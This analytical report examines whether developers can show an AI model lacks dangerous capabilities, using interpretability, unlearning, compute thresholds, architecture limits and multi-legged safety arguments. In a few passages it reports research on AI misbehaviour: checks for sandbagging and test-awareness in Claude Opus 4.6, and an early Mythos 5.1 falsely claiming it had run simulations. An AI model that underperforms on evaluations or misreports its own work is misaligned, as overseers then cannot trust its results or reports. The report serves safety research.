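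One example involved a question about antibiotic resistance in bats and a feature that was active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model remained more than 99% confident in the correct answer. The model switched to a wrong answer, with the same confidence, only when the feature was forced to a strongly negative value, around −20.

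This example weakens claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability in two ways. The model didn't need the feature to answer correctly, so a developer couldn't have inferred from an inactive feature that the model lacked the knowledge. The feature also concerned evolution, a standard biology topic, so its label would not have suggested a weapon to someone reading through a list.

Farrell and colleagues removed a significant share of the benchmark knowledge from the second model by suppressing 10 to 20 features. An existing method that retrains part of the network removed about as much and lowered scores on unrelated questions less. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that a modified version of the feature method preserves harmless knowledge better than either of these methods, so the side effects may be fixable.

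However, a low score after such an edit is hard to interpret. When Farrell and colleagues replaced the chosen directions with random ones, the second model forgot much less. But the first model scored just as badly with random directions as with the chosen ones, which suggests that the edit may have disrupted it without removing anything specific. The retraining method also made the first model choose option A for 62% of questions, up from 25%.

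Newer methods lower scores on tests of hazardous knowledge with less effect on other abilities. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that redirecting activations reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by less than one point. But the researchers relied on the benchmark at every stage. They took their target from its texts, used evaluation runs to choose the layer and strength of the intervention, and judged success by the benchmark score.

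Some evidence suggests that the effect extends beyond the published questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, both before and after the removal of knowledge. This makes it less likely that the models had only forgotten particular questions. However, the private questions came from the same project, so they probably reflect the same view of which knowledge is dangerous.

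Neither editing the activations nor suppressing features changes the model's weights, and Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that the original knowledge is still there. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the edit in place, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out. For an open-weight model, the edit is therefore a safeguard and doesn't remove the capability.

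### Circuit tracing

Probes and autoencoders mainly show what information is present at a certain point in the network. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from this, because a network may contain information that it never uses. Circuit tracing tries to follow the computation itself. A common version has four steps:

1. Choose a prompt and the part of the model's answer to explain.
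2. Replace parts of the network with a more readable substitute, built from features like those of an autoencoder.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and draw the strongest connections as a graph.
4. Change some of these features in the original network and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

For example, if the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might show a feature for Texas leading to one for Austin. Suppressing the Texas feature should then make the model less likely to answer "Austin".

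The calculation requires no labeled examples of dangerous ability, but researchers introduce them when they choose prompts, since a graph explains one answer to one prompt. A developer who traces failed attempts at a proxy task can learn how the model failed at that task, but not whether it would succeed at another. The fourth step is more independent than anything in the biology probe, because researchers compare the graph with the network's behavior rather than with an answer key. This comparison shows whether the explanation is right, but not whether the computation is dangerous.

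Tracing could be most useful for distinguishing kinds of failure. A graph might show that the model reached the correct answer internally and then suppressed it, which would be a clear warning that the test had understated its ability. If the graph shows only a guess, that is some evidence that the model really didn't know the answer to that question. Such findings may not carry over to the next model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that studies of the mechanisms behind refusals concern particular model families and don't certify a model's overall safety.

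### How developers use internals in 2026

Developers' published assessments mostly use interpretability to study a model's intentions and tests to judge its abilities. For example, Anthropic has used circuit-tracing graphs as one of several tools in an alignment assessment. The evidence on biological capabilities in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 comes from automated and human-run evaluations, and Anthropic also referred to its "evaluation portfolio" when it concluded that Opus 5.5 was below CB-2.

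Google DeepMind took a similar approach when it argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company argued that a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert to do this, and used proxy tasks to show that Gemini lacked at least one of them. Anyone adding evidence from the model's internals would first have to decide what counts as situational awareness inside a network.

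The most relevant experiment in these documents is a check for sandbagging in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers recorded the model's activations on pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other not, and subtracted one from the other to get a direction that represents awareness of being tested. They then suppressed such directions, and others associated with refusal, while the model answered questions about laboratory protocols and cloning. If the model had been holding back, its scores should have risen, but they did not change significantly.

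This is useful but limited evidence against one kind of measurement error. Anthropic notes that these biology questions were separate from its tests for dangerous capabilities. In another experiment, about blackmail, the same technique almost eliminated the model's explicit mentions of being tested, but a tool for interpreting its activations still detected signs of unspoken awareness fairly often. The model may therefore still have recognized the biology questions as a test.

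By September, Anthropic was using a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 reported that a new strategy had won "in my runs". The descriptions of its activations indicated that it was making this up and had never run the simulation. But when Anthropic looked for sandbagging on its dangerous-capability tests, it used a sample of 800 transcripts and did not examine the model's internals.

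*DANGERLENS* (2026) comes closer to assessing dangerous ability. It compares models that received the same final safety training, some of which had seen harmful examples beforehand. Such models may behave alike but differ internally. The method tries to separate signs that a model has harmful goals and the means to achieve them from signs that it merely recognizes a hazard. A developer would need this distinction because a model must recognize dangerous requests to refuse them, so a probe that reacts to "danger" could be detecting a safeguard.

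### How independent are internals of the test?

The three questions about target, calibration and cut-off give different answers for each method.

| | Target | Calibration | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for hazardous biology | Benchmark questions | Answer key, and models known to have the ability | Chance, or the level in models that passed the test |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features learned without labels, from which people then choose | Passages that activate each feature | No natural one |
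| Circuit tracing | Prompts that researchers choose | Changes to the network itself | No natural one |

The biology probe fits the claim that all evidence relies on the same definition of danger. The other two methods fit it less well, and there are two good reasons to think the model's internals can add something.

A model's internals can reveal ability that the model doesn't display. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, used linear probes to measure a language model's knowledge of hazards in a safety-critical task. They found nearly perfect knowledge in the activations, far better than the model's answers showed. A developer who looked only at the answers would have underestimated what the model had learned. However, Basu and colleagues also tried four ways of using internals to correct the answers, and even the best fixed only a minority of the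 errors. Knowledge that nobody can get out of a model may be of little use to an attacker, at least until someone finds a better method. Comparing the probe's results with the model's answers still guards against measurement error, even if the probe and the test share a definition of the capability.

The other reason is that features learned without labels can reveal something no test was looking for. Anthropic's researchers compared versions of Opus 4.6 from different stages of training and looked through the features whose activity had changed the most. One of them, which concerned spiritual and metaphysical content, had become more active across many kinds of test. This is hardly a dangerous capability, but the same method could find a feature related to an overlooked route to a weapon. Finding one would be evidence against the definition itself, which rerunning the same test could never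 provide.

Even this search was not completely open-ended, because researchers measured the features' activity on transcripts they had chosen. A feature for something absent from those transcripts would not have activated. A developer could use a much wider range of text, but would then have far more changes to examine.

A reviewer also has to recognize which features matter. If Jia and colleagues are right that basic skills are enough for biological misuse, the relevant features might have labels like "laboratory hygiene" or "following a recipe", and a reviewer who expected advanced virology would overlook them.

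Examining a model's internals also doesn't establish how much of an ability is too much. This is difficult even with test scores. Opus 4.6 scored 60% on a set of "creative biology" questions, and biologists with PhDs had scored 14% on a subset of them, but Anthropic still found it unclear what score should count as a pass. Internal measurements have no human score for comparison. The most obvious substitute is the level found in models that have already crossed a behavioral threshold, but the cut-off would then depend on the behavioral test.

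## Evidence from compute and architecture

A developer can also argue that a model's training used too little computation for a dangerous ability to appear, or that the model's architecture rules the ability out. A model can't change its training compute or architecture by sandbagging, so both arguments help against that kind of measurement error. They help less clearly against definition error, because the developer still has to connect the amount of computation or the design to a claim about danger.

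### From compute to a test score

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Most current language models are transformers, networks that process all parts of a text in parallel through a fixed stack of layers. Researchers usually estimate a transformer's training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained has 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 315 billion tokens, which gives an estimate of 5.7 × 10^21 operations.

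Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that relate compute to loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form:

L = h + c / C^γ

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and h is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Researchers find the constants h, c and γ by training models of several sizes. If γ were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the loss above h. Loss falls so smoothly that developers can often predict a large model's loss from the losses of much smaller ones.

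But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and no single value means that a model can help make a weapon. The developer needs a second curve relating compute to scores on a task. Because scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, researchers usually fit an S-shaped curve, on which every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by the same factor.

Suppose the models in one family score 10% on a proxy task after 10^22 operations of training and 20% after 10^23. The odds of success have risen from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. If the odds rise by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in compute, the score will be 36% after 10^24 operations and 56% after 10^25. A developer with a cut-off of 50% would expect to reach it at about 5 × 10^24 operations, and could argue that a model trained with a fiftieth of that compute is safely below the cut-off.

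The result is very sensitive to the data. If the second score were 15% instead of 20%, the same calculation would put the 50% mark at about 5.6 × 10^26, more than a hundred times higher. The developer's choice of cut-off also matters, since lowering it from 50% to 30% lowers the compute limit by a factor of 11. And the developer can't tell from the curve whether the proxy task was the wrong one.

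### Predicting strong models from weak ones

Two data points are obviously too few, but a family of models often has only three to five members. Ruan and colleagues got around this by combining many families:

1. They collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.
2. They reduced each model's scores to three summary numbers, which together account for about 97% of the variation. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounts for nearly 80% by itself.
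3. They fitted a curve that predicts performance on another task from these numbers.
4. They checked the predictions on stronger models that they had left out of the fit.

By default, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve on the 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10^22 operations, the amount used to train the smallest Llama 2 model, and predicted the other 30. The predictions worked well even for tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly at a certain model size. They also held for models released after the paper, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. In a separate test, the researchers accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on collections of agent tasks from the results of weaker models.

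This helps forecasting but is a problem for the compute argument, because predictions from compute alone were much worse. Within a model family, the first summary number rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, but the same compute produces different levels of ability in different families because developers differ in their data and methods. Ruan and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many operations a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model, but the estimate requires that model's benchmark scores.

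The benchmarks test general ability, with tasks such as school mathematics problems and short programming exercises. An error in a test of bioweapons knowledge wouldn't affect their results, so this part of the argument is partly independent of the dangerous-capability tests. But to decide how much general ability is too much, the developer needs examples of models that did or didn't have the dangerous ability, and identifying them requires a dangerous-capability test.

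### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have used compute more simply, by setting a number of training operations above which extra duties apply. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to Heim and Koessler, the provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required companies to report on models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models above the same threshold. The EU threshold is still in place, and *Beyond Training* (September 2026), a paper on regulating AI after training, treats it as part of current practice.

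In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) objected that no policy with a compute threshold had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a smaller or larger number. The objection also applies to SB 53, in which California later adopted one of these numbers. Hooker described the thresholds as precautionary because no model in use at the time had reached 10^26, and legislators were acting on a belief about what larger models might do.

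The missing justification for the 10^25 compute threshold complicates the claim that every leg of the argument shares one definition of danger. Nobody seems to have derived the threshold from a weapons quiz or a hacking exercise, so a mistake in those tests can't have carried over to it. But the threshold is independent of those tests because it has little to do with dangerous ability, which also makes it poor evidence that a model just below it is safe.

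A model above the EU threshold counts as risky unless shown otherwise, but a model below it doesn't count as safe. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that regulators can also classify models using "indicators and benchmarks". A developer who cites the threshold in an inability argument is therefore using it for an unintended purpose.

### The argument over compute in 2024

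Heim and Koessler make the best case for compute thresholds, though a modest one. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and pose more risk. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, a cloud provider can check it without learning trade secrets, and a compute threshold spares small companies that could never afford to train a dangerous model. No other measure has all these advantages. However, they call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They want regulators to use it as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and to rely on capability tests and other evidence when deciding which safeguards a model needs.

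Hooker doubted that compute and risk were related closely enough for a fixed compute threshold to be useful. Better data and training methods had let small models overtake much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also argued that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale.

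These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the problem because they are based on parameters, while the laws are based on operations. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but its developers trained it on about four times as much text, so by the 6 × N × D estimate it used about a fifth of the compute. It is still the better model despite using much less compute.

Hooker instead proposed a threshold that moves with the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures. A moving threshold would keep regulators from being overwhelmed, but it only shows how a model ranks among its contemporaries. Like Moonshot's promise to stay behind the best closed models, it would be of little use in an inability argument, because a model can rank below others and still have dangerous capabilities.

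Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to what the thresholds were for. The dispute hardly matters for an inability argument, because both sides agree that compute alone can't show whether a model is dangerous.

### How the link has loosened since

Later work has mostly strengthened Hooker's side. The simplest problem is that training becomes more efficient, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model trained with a tenth of the compute of the first dangerous model has a comfortable margin today, but in a little over three years a new model trained with that much compute could be just as dangerous. An argument about the old model still holds because that model hasn't changed, but the curve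 used in the argument no longer applies to new models.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher", weakens the link further. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, a paper from July 2025, notes that this separates a model's abilities from the original training run. Fenwick describes a student that is nearly as capable as its teacher but falls below 10^25 operations. Whether the student falls below that number depends on how regulators count. The AI Act's Recital 111, which Heim and Koessler quote, includes the generation of synthetic data in the total. That seems to cover the compute the teacher uses to write examples, but the recital doesn't mention the much larger amount used to train the teacher.

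Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much compute as the main run. They still recommend counting only the main run, because outsiders fine-tune the same model many times and nobody could keep the total up to date. This is sensible for a regulator who needs a workable rule. But the developer of an open-weight model has to assume that somebody will apply these enhancements, so a margin in training compute smaller than about 20-fold offers little protection.

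Finally, users can give the model more compute when they run it, by letting it reason for longer or by having it try many times and keeping the best result. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a paper from March 2025, argues that this could make a model below a legal threshold as powerful as one above it. The threshold could also count the compute used to run the model, but the result would then depend on what each user does with it.

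The effect varies greatly between kinds of harm. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 2% of independent attempts. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 87%, and the attacker can tell automatically which attempt worked. A model that gives a correct laboratory protocol 2% of the time is much less useful, because the attacker might need weeks of lab work to find out that a protocol is wrong. Extra compute also has limits. The March 2025 paper suggests that a user who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much compute might be unable to use most of it without further research.

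*Beyond Training* reports that the literature is converging on the view that compute thresholds can serve as a first screen but can't regulate AI by themselves, which is close to what Heim and Koessler proposed. But the screen is becoming less selective. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26.

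Compute thresholds can also miss small specialized models. The protein model trained with 5.7 × 10^21 operations used less than 1/1,700 of the compute set by the EU threshold, yet it learned to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some models trained with little compute could pose a significant risk, and suggest that other rules should partly deal with them.

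### What a transformer can do in one pass

An architecture argument could be much stronger than a compute argument, because mathematicians can sometimes prove that a design cannot do something. The best-known result of this kind is in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022), which proves that a transformer that answers immediately after reading its input can solve only problems in a fairly small class called TC0.

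TC0 is a class of problems that shallow circuits can solve. A circuit here is a network of gates that each take in zeros and ones and output a zero or a one. Some gates compute "and", "or" or "not", and others output a one if most of their inputs are ones. The circuit's depth is the number of gates in the longest chain between input and output. For a problem in TC0, the depth stays the same however long the input gets, and the total number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

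The proof that transformers stay within this class works roughly as follows:

1. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which doesn't increase with the length of the text.
2. Within a layer, the network processes all positions in the text at once.
3. If the network stores its numbers with limited precision, a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce everything one layer does.
4. Joining one such circuit for each layer gives a deeper circuit, but its depth is still fixed.

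A longer text therefore gives the transformer more work to do in parallel, but no more sequential steps. For example, a model might be told that a ball is under one of five cups, given a list of hundreds of rearrangements of the cups, and asked where the ball ends up. A person would follow the ball through each rearrangement in turn. A one-pass transformer can take only as many sequential steps as it has layers, so if there is no shortcut, it will fail once the list is long enough. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes an experiment of this type, with five possible answers. In most cases, models that had to answer at once were right about 20% of the time, the same as guessing.

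If some standard conjectures are true, one-pass transformers also can't reliably solve systems of linear equations or general planning problems. This doesn't necessarily mean that such a model couldn't plan a complicated attack.

That conclusion would be much too strong, even for one-pass models. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their result applies only when the input is long enough, so a transformer may solve short problems easily. The result also concerns exact solutions, and a plan doesn't have to be perfect to be dangerous. Many dangerous questions also don't need long chains of steps, since recalling a fact about a virus, for example, is closer to looking something up.

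The conjectures could also turn out to be false. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, which are roughly the problems computers can solve in practice. Most researchers expect that it is smaller. But in October 2026, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, another widely used conjecture from which researchers had derived many other hardness results, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation doesn't affect the limit on transformers, which depends on different conjectures, but it is a reason not to base a safety case on an unproven conjecture, even one that seems solid.

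### How written reasoning lifts the limit

The more serious problem is that language models rarely answer in one pass. They produce a token, add it to the text, and read the result to produce the next. Merrill and Sabharwal say their proof doesn't cover this case. A model that works through a problem in writing can note the ball's position after each rearrangement, so it only has to work out one step at a time.

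Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps. The answer depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Also problems like the five cups, which require tracking a fixed number of possible states |
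| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

With unlimited steps, Kolaitis and Sengupta report, a transformer can simulate any computer program.

These results show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them, so the results don't prove that a particular model can solve hard problems. An inability argument, however, needs a proof that the model can't solve them, and that proof doesn't hold if the model can reason in writing.

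A developer can't easily restore the limit by preventing the model from reasoning in writing. An ordinary long answer still gives it many steps. A user could also ask about one rearrangement at a time and copy each answer into the next question. Some newer designs, called looped transformers, pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly without producing text. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), they can match what written reasoning achieves in the same number of rounds.

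The limit is more relevant to testing. In some multiple-choice tests, researchers read only the probability that the model gives each answer, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their fill-in test. The model then has to judge each answer without working anything out in writing. This is one of the few situations where the limit applies, so a low score could partly reflect the test format. The same model might do better for a user who lets it write out its reasoning.

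### Missing inputs, outputs and parameters

A simpler architecture argument is that the model lacks a necessary input or output. GPT-2, for example, can't process audio. The protein models are a clearer case because they handle only protein sequences. They can't write a phishing email or answer a beginner's question about a failed experiment, regardless of their size or how hard anyone tries to elicit their abilities.

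People can often connect a model to other software, which weakens this argument. GPT-2 can't hear, but a transcription program could pass it the words of a phone call, and a speech program could read out its reply. Developers have given language models sight by attaching an image network and training the two together. A language model could also run a protein model as a tool and explain the results to someone who wouldn't have understood them alone. So even if a model can't do something by itself, a system that includes it may be able to. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't control what systems other people build with it.

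Developers can also remove knowledge from a network on purpose. Maiwald and colleagues describe a method that confines knowledge of a dangerous subject to a small group of parameters during training. The developer then deletes those parameters before release. They cite three studies of the method, by Cloud and colleagues (2024), Shilov and colleagues (2025) and Roland and colleagues (2026). One advantage over filtering the training data is that a single training run produces two models, a full version that the developer can offer to trusted users and a reduced version for everyone else.

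Deleting parameters is also more thorough than suppressing features in a finished model, because anyone who downloads the reduced version doesn't get the deleted part. In principle, an auditor could confirm the deletion by comparing the two versions, without prompting either. But this would show only that some parameters are gone. The remaining parameters could still contain dangerous knowledge that the developer failed to label, so the method depends on a definition of danger and on tests, much as a data filter does.

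### Where the definitions come from

The three questions about target, calibration and cut-off separate these arguments clearly:

| Argument | Target | Calibration | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, with a fitted curve | Score on a chosen task | Earlier models' benchmark scores | Pass mark on that task |
| Compute, with a legal threshold | General ability | None | A number that legislators chose |
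| One-pass limit | A mathematical class of problems | None | None |
| Missing input or output | The kind of data the model handles | None | None |
| Deleted parameters | Material that someone labeled dangerous | Those labels | Remaining score, or cost of retraining |

The fitted curve and the deleted parameters are consistent with the claim that all evidence shares one definition of danger. The other three kinds of evidence aren't, since an error in a weapons test would leave them unchanged. But these three give only limited support to the argument that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. The legal threshold has no established connection to danger, and the one-pass limit rarely applies to models in use. A missing input or output can be decisive, but mostly for narrow models, and only if nobody supplies the missing part.

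### Models far below any threshold

The best counterexample to the claim is a model so weak that it would count as safe under any reasonable definition, such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It could write fluent paragraphs but often contradicted itself within a page. One definition of danger might cover helping beginners copy a known weapon, another helping experts design a new one, and a third a model attacking computer networks by itself. GPT-2 meets none of these definitions, because each requires correct advice or actions over many connected steps.

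A developer can show this with ordinary tests of reading, arithmetic and programming that weren't designed with weapons in mind. The evidence still comes from the model's behavior, but it doesn't depend on a particular threat model, proxy task or cut-off. If experts later discover that they overlooked an easier route to a biological weapon, GPT-2 will almost certainly be unable to help with that route either.

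A model's training compute must be far enough below the danger threshold to cover both the disagreement between definitions and everything people might do to improve the model. As an illustration, suppose that models become dangerous somewhere between 10^24 and 10^26 training operations, depending on the definition. Suppose also that improvements after training could have the same effect as 20 times more training compute, and that extra compute during use could add another factor of 10, for a total of 200. A model would then have to stay below 5 × 10^21 operations to be safe under even the strictest definition. The margin also shrinks for new models as training becomes more efficient.

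A critic could object that "any reasonable definition" brings the shared definition back in, because somebody has to decide what is reasonable. This objection has some force for specialized models. A reviewer who thought only of chatbots would dismiss the 3-billion-parameter protein model because it can't give terrorists useful advice, but a biologist might worry about its predictions for viral mutations. So the argument requires a model that is weak in general and has no special skill in a dangerous field, such as a small chess program. A small biology model needs closer review to establish that it meets the second condition.

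With that exception, the argument is useful because it covers a very large number of models and a developer or regulator can apply it with little effort before any elaborate testing. Such early screening is also the most convincing use of a compute threshold, provided the threshold is low enough. Nobody has shown that every model below 10^25 is harmless under all reasonable definitions, though that threshold may be practical for deciding which companies have to file reports.

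Near the threshold, the compute argument is no longer independent of the behavioral test. In the illustration, a model trained with 10^25 operations is dangerous under some definitions and safe under others. Measuring its compute more precisely wouldn't resolve this, because the definitions disagree about where the threshold belongs. To set the threshold, the developer has to choose a threat model, decide how much help is unacceptable, and find out which models provide that much. The compute argument then relies on the same definition of danger as the behavioral test.

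Developers most need independent evidence in the cases where compute and architecture can't provide it. GPT-2 doesn't need a long safety case, but Anthropic needed one for its difficult judgment that Mythos 5 was below CB-2. Anthropic couldn't point to a small training run or a missing input, because Mythos 5 was among the most capable models of its time and could read and write about nearly anything.

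## How much confidence legs add when they share a definition

Suppose a model is close to a capability threshold and its developer presents four findings as evidence that it remains below. The model fails the proxy tasks, a filter removed the relevant documents from its training data, a probe finds no trace of the dangerous knowledge, and a curve fitted to earlier models predicts a low score. Four findings that agree sound far more convincing than one, and safety engineers have been developing a theory since the early 2000s of how much confidence the additional findings add.

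### Doubt about evidence and doubt about assumptions

Engineers call an argument with several lines of evidence multi-legged. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had two legs for the software in its protection system, one about the quality of the development process and the other about the finished software. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) points out that engineers had used such arguments for years without a theory of how much confidence a second leg adds, and proposes a tentative first theory.

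Doubt about a safety claim can come from limited evidence or from the assumptions used to interpret it. For example, engineers might want to show that a protection system fails on fewer than one in a thousand demands. If they run 4,603 test demands without a failure, they can be 99% confident in that claim, provided the test demands are typical of real ones. More testing would reduce the remaining 1% of doubt, but it can't show that the test demands are typical. If the engineers are only 99% sure of that assumption, their total doubt roughly doubles, to 2%.

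For one leg, the formula is:

doubt ≤ a(1 − p) + p

Here a is the doubt that remains even if the assumptions are true, and p is the probability that they are false. The formula is deliberately pessimistic, because it counts the claim as false whenever the assumptions are. For two equally good legs it becomes:

doubt ≤ a(1 − r) + r

where r is the probability that the assumptions of both legs are false. This is pessimistic too, since two sound legs count for no more than one. The table gives the results when a and p are both 10%.

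| Legs | Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 81% |
| Two | 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| Two | 5% | 85.5% |
| Two | 1% (as if they failed independently) | 89.1% |
| Two | 0% (they never fail together) | 90% |

A second leg can therefore remove nearly all the doubt about assumptions, or none of it. With independent assumptions, confidence rises to 97.2% if Bloomfield and Littlewood treat the claim as certain whenever both legs are sound, but they say this may be unrealistically optimistic.

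In these formulas, as engineers collect more evidence and a approaches zero, the doubt left by one leg approaches p and the doubt left by two legs approaches r. If the legs share an assumption, r is at least the probability that the assumption is false. So if all of the 10% doubt concerned whether a capability threshold captures the danger, the second leg would add no confidence, however carefully the developer carried it out.

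Bloomfield and Littlewood expect some dependence even between legs that share no obvious assumption, because finding one assumption false suggests that the engineers understand the system less well than they thought. They also cite a study of physicists, who for more than a century overestimated the accuracy of constants such as the speed of light, even though many laboratories had checked one another's work.

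Engineers can try to do better than independence by designing the second leg to be strong where the first is weak. In the example, halving the chance that both sets of assumptions are false, from 1% to 0.5%, raises confidence only slightly, to 89.55%. A leg designed this way may also have to rest on weaker assumptions, and it would then need more evidence to support the same claim.

### Two legs that depend on one specification

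*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examines a case in which the shared assumption is explicit. Engineers write a specification of what a piece of software should do. For one leg of the argument, they prove mathematically that the program meets the specification. For the other, they run the program on thousands of inputs, and an "oracle" judges whether each output is right.

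People who build an oracle usually rely on the specification, so a mistake in it can affect both legs. The proof then shows that the program meets the mistaken specification, and the oracle accepts the wrong outputs. Littlewood and Wright represented this with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities influence which others. In their network, arrows lead from the specification to the proof, the oracle and the program itself.

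The parts of an inability argument correspond roughly to the parts of this network:

| Software | AI model |
|---|---|
| Specification | Capability threshold and proxy tasks |
| Proof that the program meets the specification | Filter or probe built from the same tasks |
| Oracle | Answer key and cut-off |
| Probability of failure in use | Probability that the model is dangerous |

The analogy between specifications and thresholds is loose. A bad specification tends to produce a bad program because engineers build the program from it, but a badly written threshold doesn't make a model more dangerous. In the network, a specification is also either correct or incorrect, while a threshold may be right for novices and wrong for experts.

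A more important difference is that an oracle can be right when the specification is wrong. A tester who sees a protection system fail to respond to a fire will notice the problem even if the system meets its specification, but an answer key for virology questions can't show that virology was the wrong subject to test. Legs that share a threshold may therefore depend on each other more than the two software legs do.

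In the most favorable example, the proof or testing alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. Littlewood and Wright therefore report that a second leg can cut doubt to about a third. The example is less encouraging than it looks because the text describes errors in the specification and the oracle as positively associated, with a covariance of 0.075, while the printed probabilities imply −0.075. With those probabilities, both are wrong 10% of the time, compared with 17.5% if the errors were unrelated.

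The reported doubts match the printed probabilities, so the large benefit comes from a case in which the two errors occur together less often than they would if they were independent. With a positive association of the same size, the paper's formula gives a doubt of about 0.09 for the two legs together, so the second leg would remove only about a quarter of the doubt. In another example, where the association is positive, the proof alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, testing alone leaves 0.074, and both together leave 0.062, so adding the proof to the tests removes about a sixth of the doubt.

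A second leg can lower confidence. In one of the paper's examples, an expert starts 80% confident in the claim. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would by themselves raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is only 96.7%, lower than with the tests alone.

This happens because the expert thought the program had less than a 1% chance of passing the proof if the specification was correct, while Littlewood and Wright assume that any program passes if the specification is wrong. A pass after the tests therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the beliefs in this example seem unrealistic, and they take no position on whether such cases occur in practice.

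Suppose an AI model answers graduate-level biology questions with ease but scores no better than chance on a weapons quiz, and a probe built from the quiz also finds nothing. A reviewer might reasonably conclude that the quiz is faulty. The probe's null result would strengthen that suspicion more than the case for safety.

### The limit that a shared definition sets

The effect of a shared threshold can be worked out exactly with a few lines of probability. Let H mean that the model is dangerous, D that it is above the threshold as defined, and E all the evidence from the legs. A dangerous model is either above the threshold or below it, so:

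P(H | E) = P(H | D, E) P(D | E) + P(H | not D, E) P(not D | E)

Now suppose that the legs bear on H only through D. In other words, if a reviewer already knew for certain whether the model was above the threshold, the test scores, filter records and probe results would tell the reviewer nothing more about whether it was dangerous. E then drops out of two of the terms:

P(H | E) = P(H | D) P(D | E) + P(H | not D) P(not D | E)

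The right-hand side is a weighted average of P(H | D) and P(H | not D). The evidence changes the weights but not the two probabilities, and an average can't be lower than the smaller of them. Unless models below the threshold are more dangerous than models above it, the smaller one is P(H | not D), the miss rate. Adding legs can bring the average close to the miss rate but never below it.

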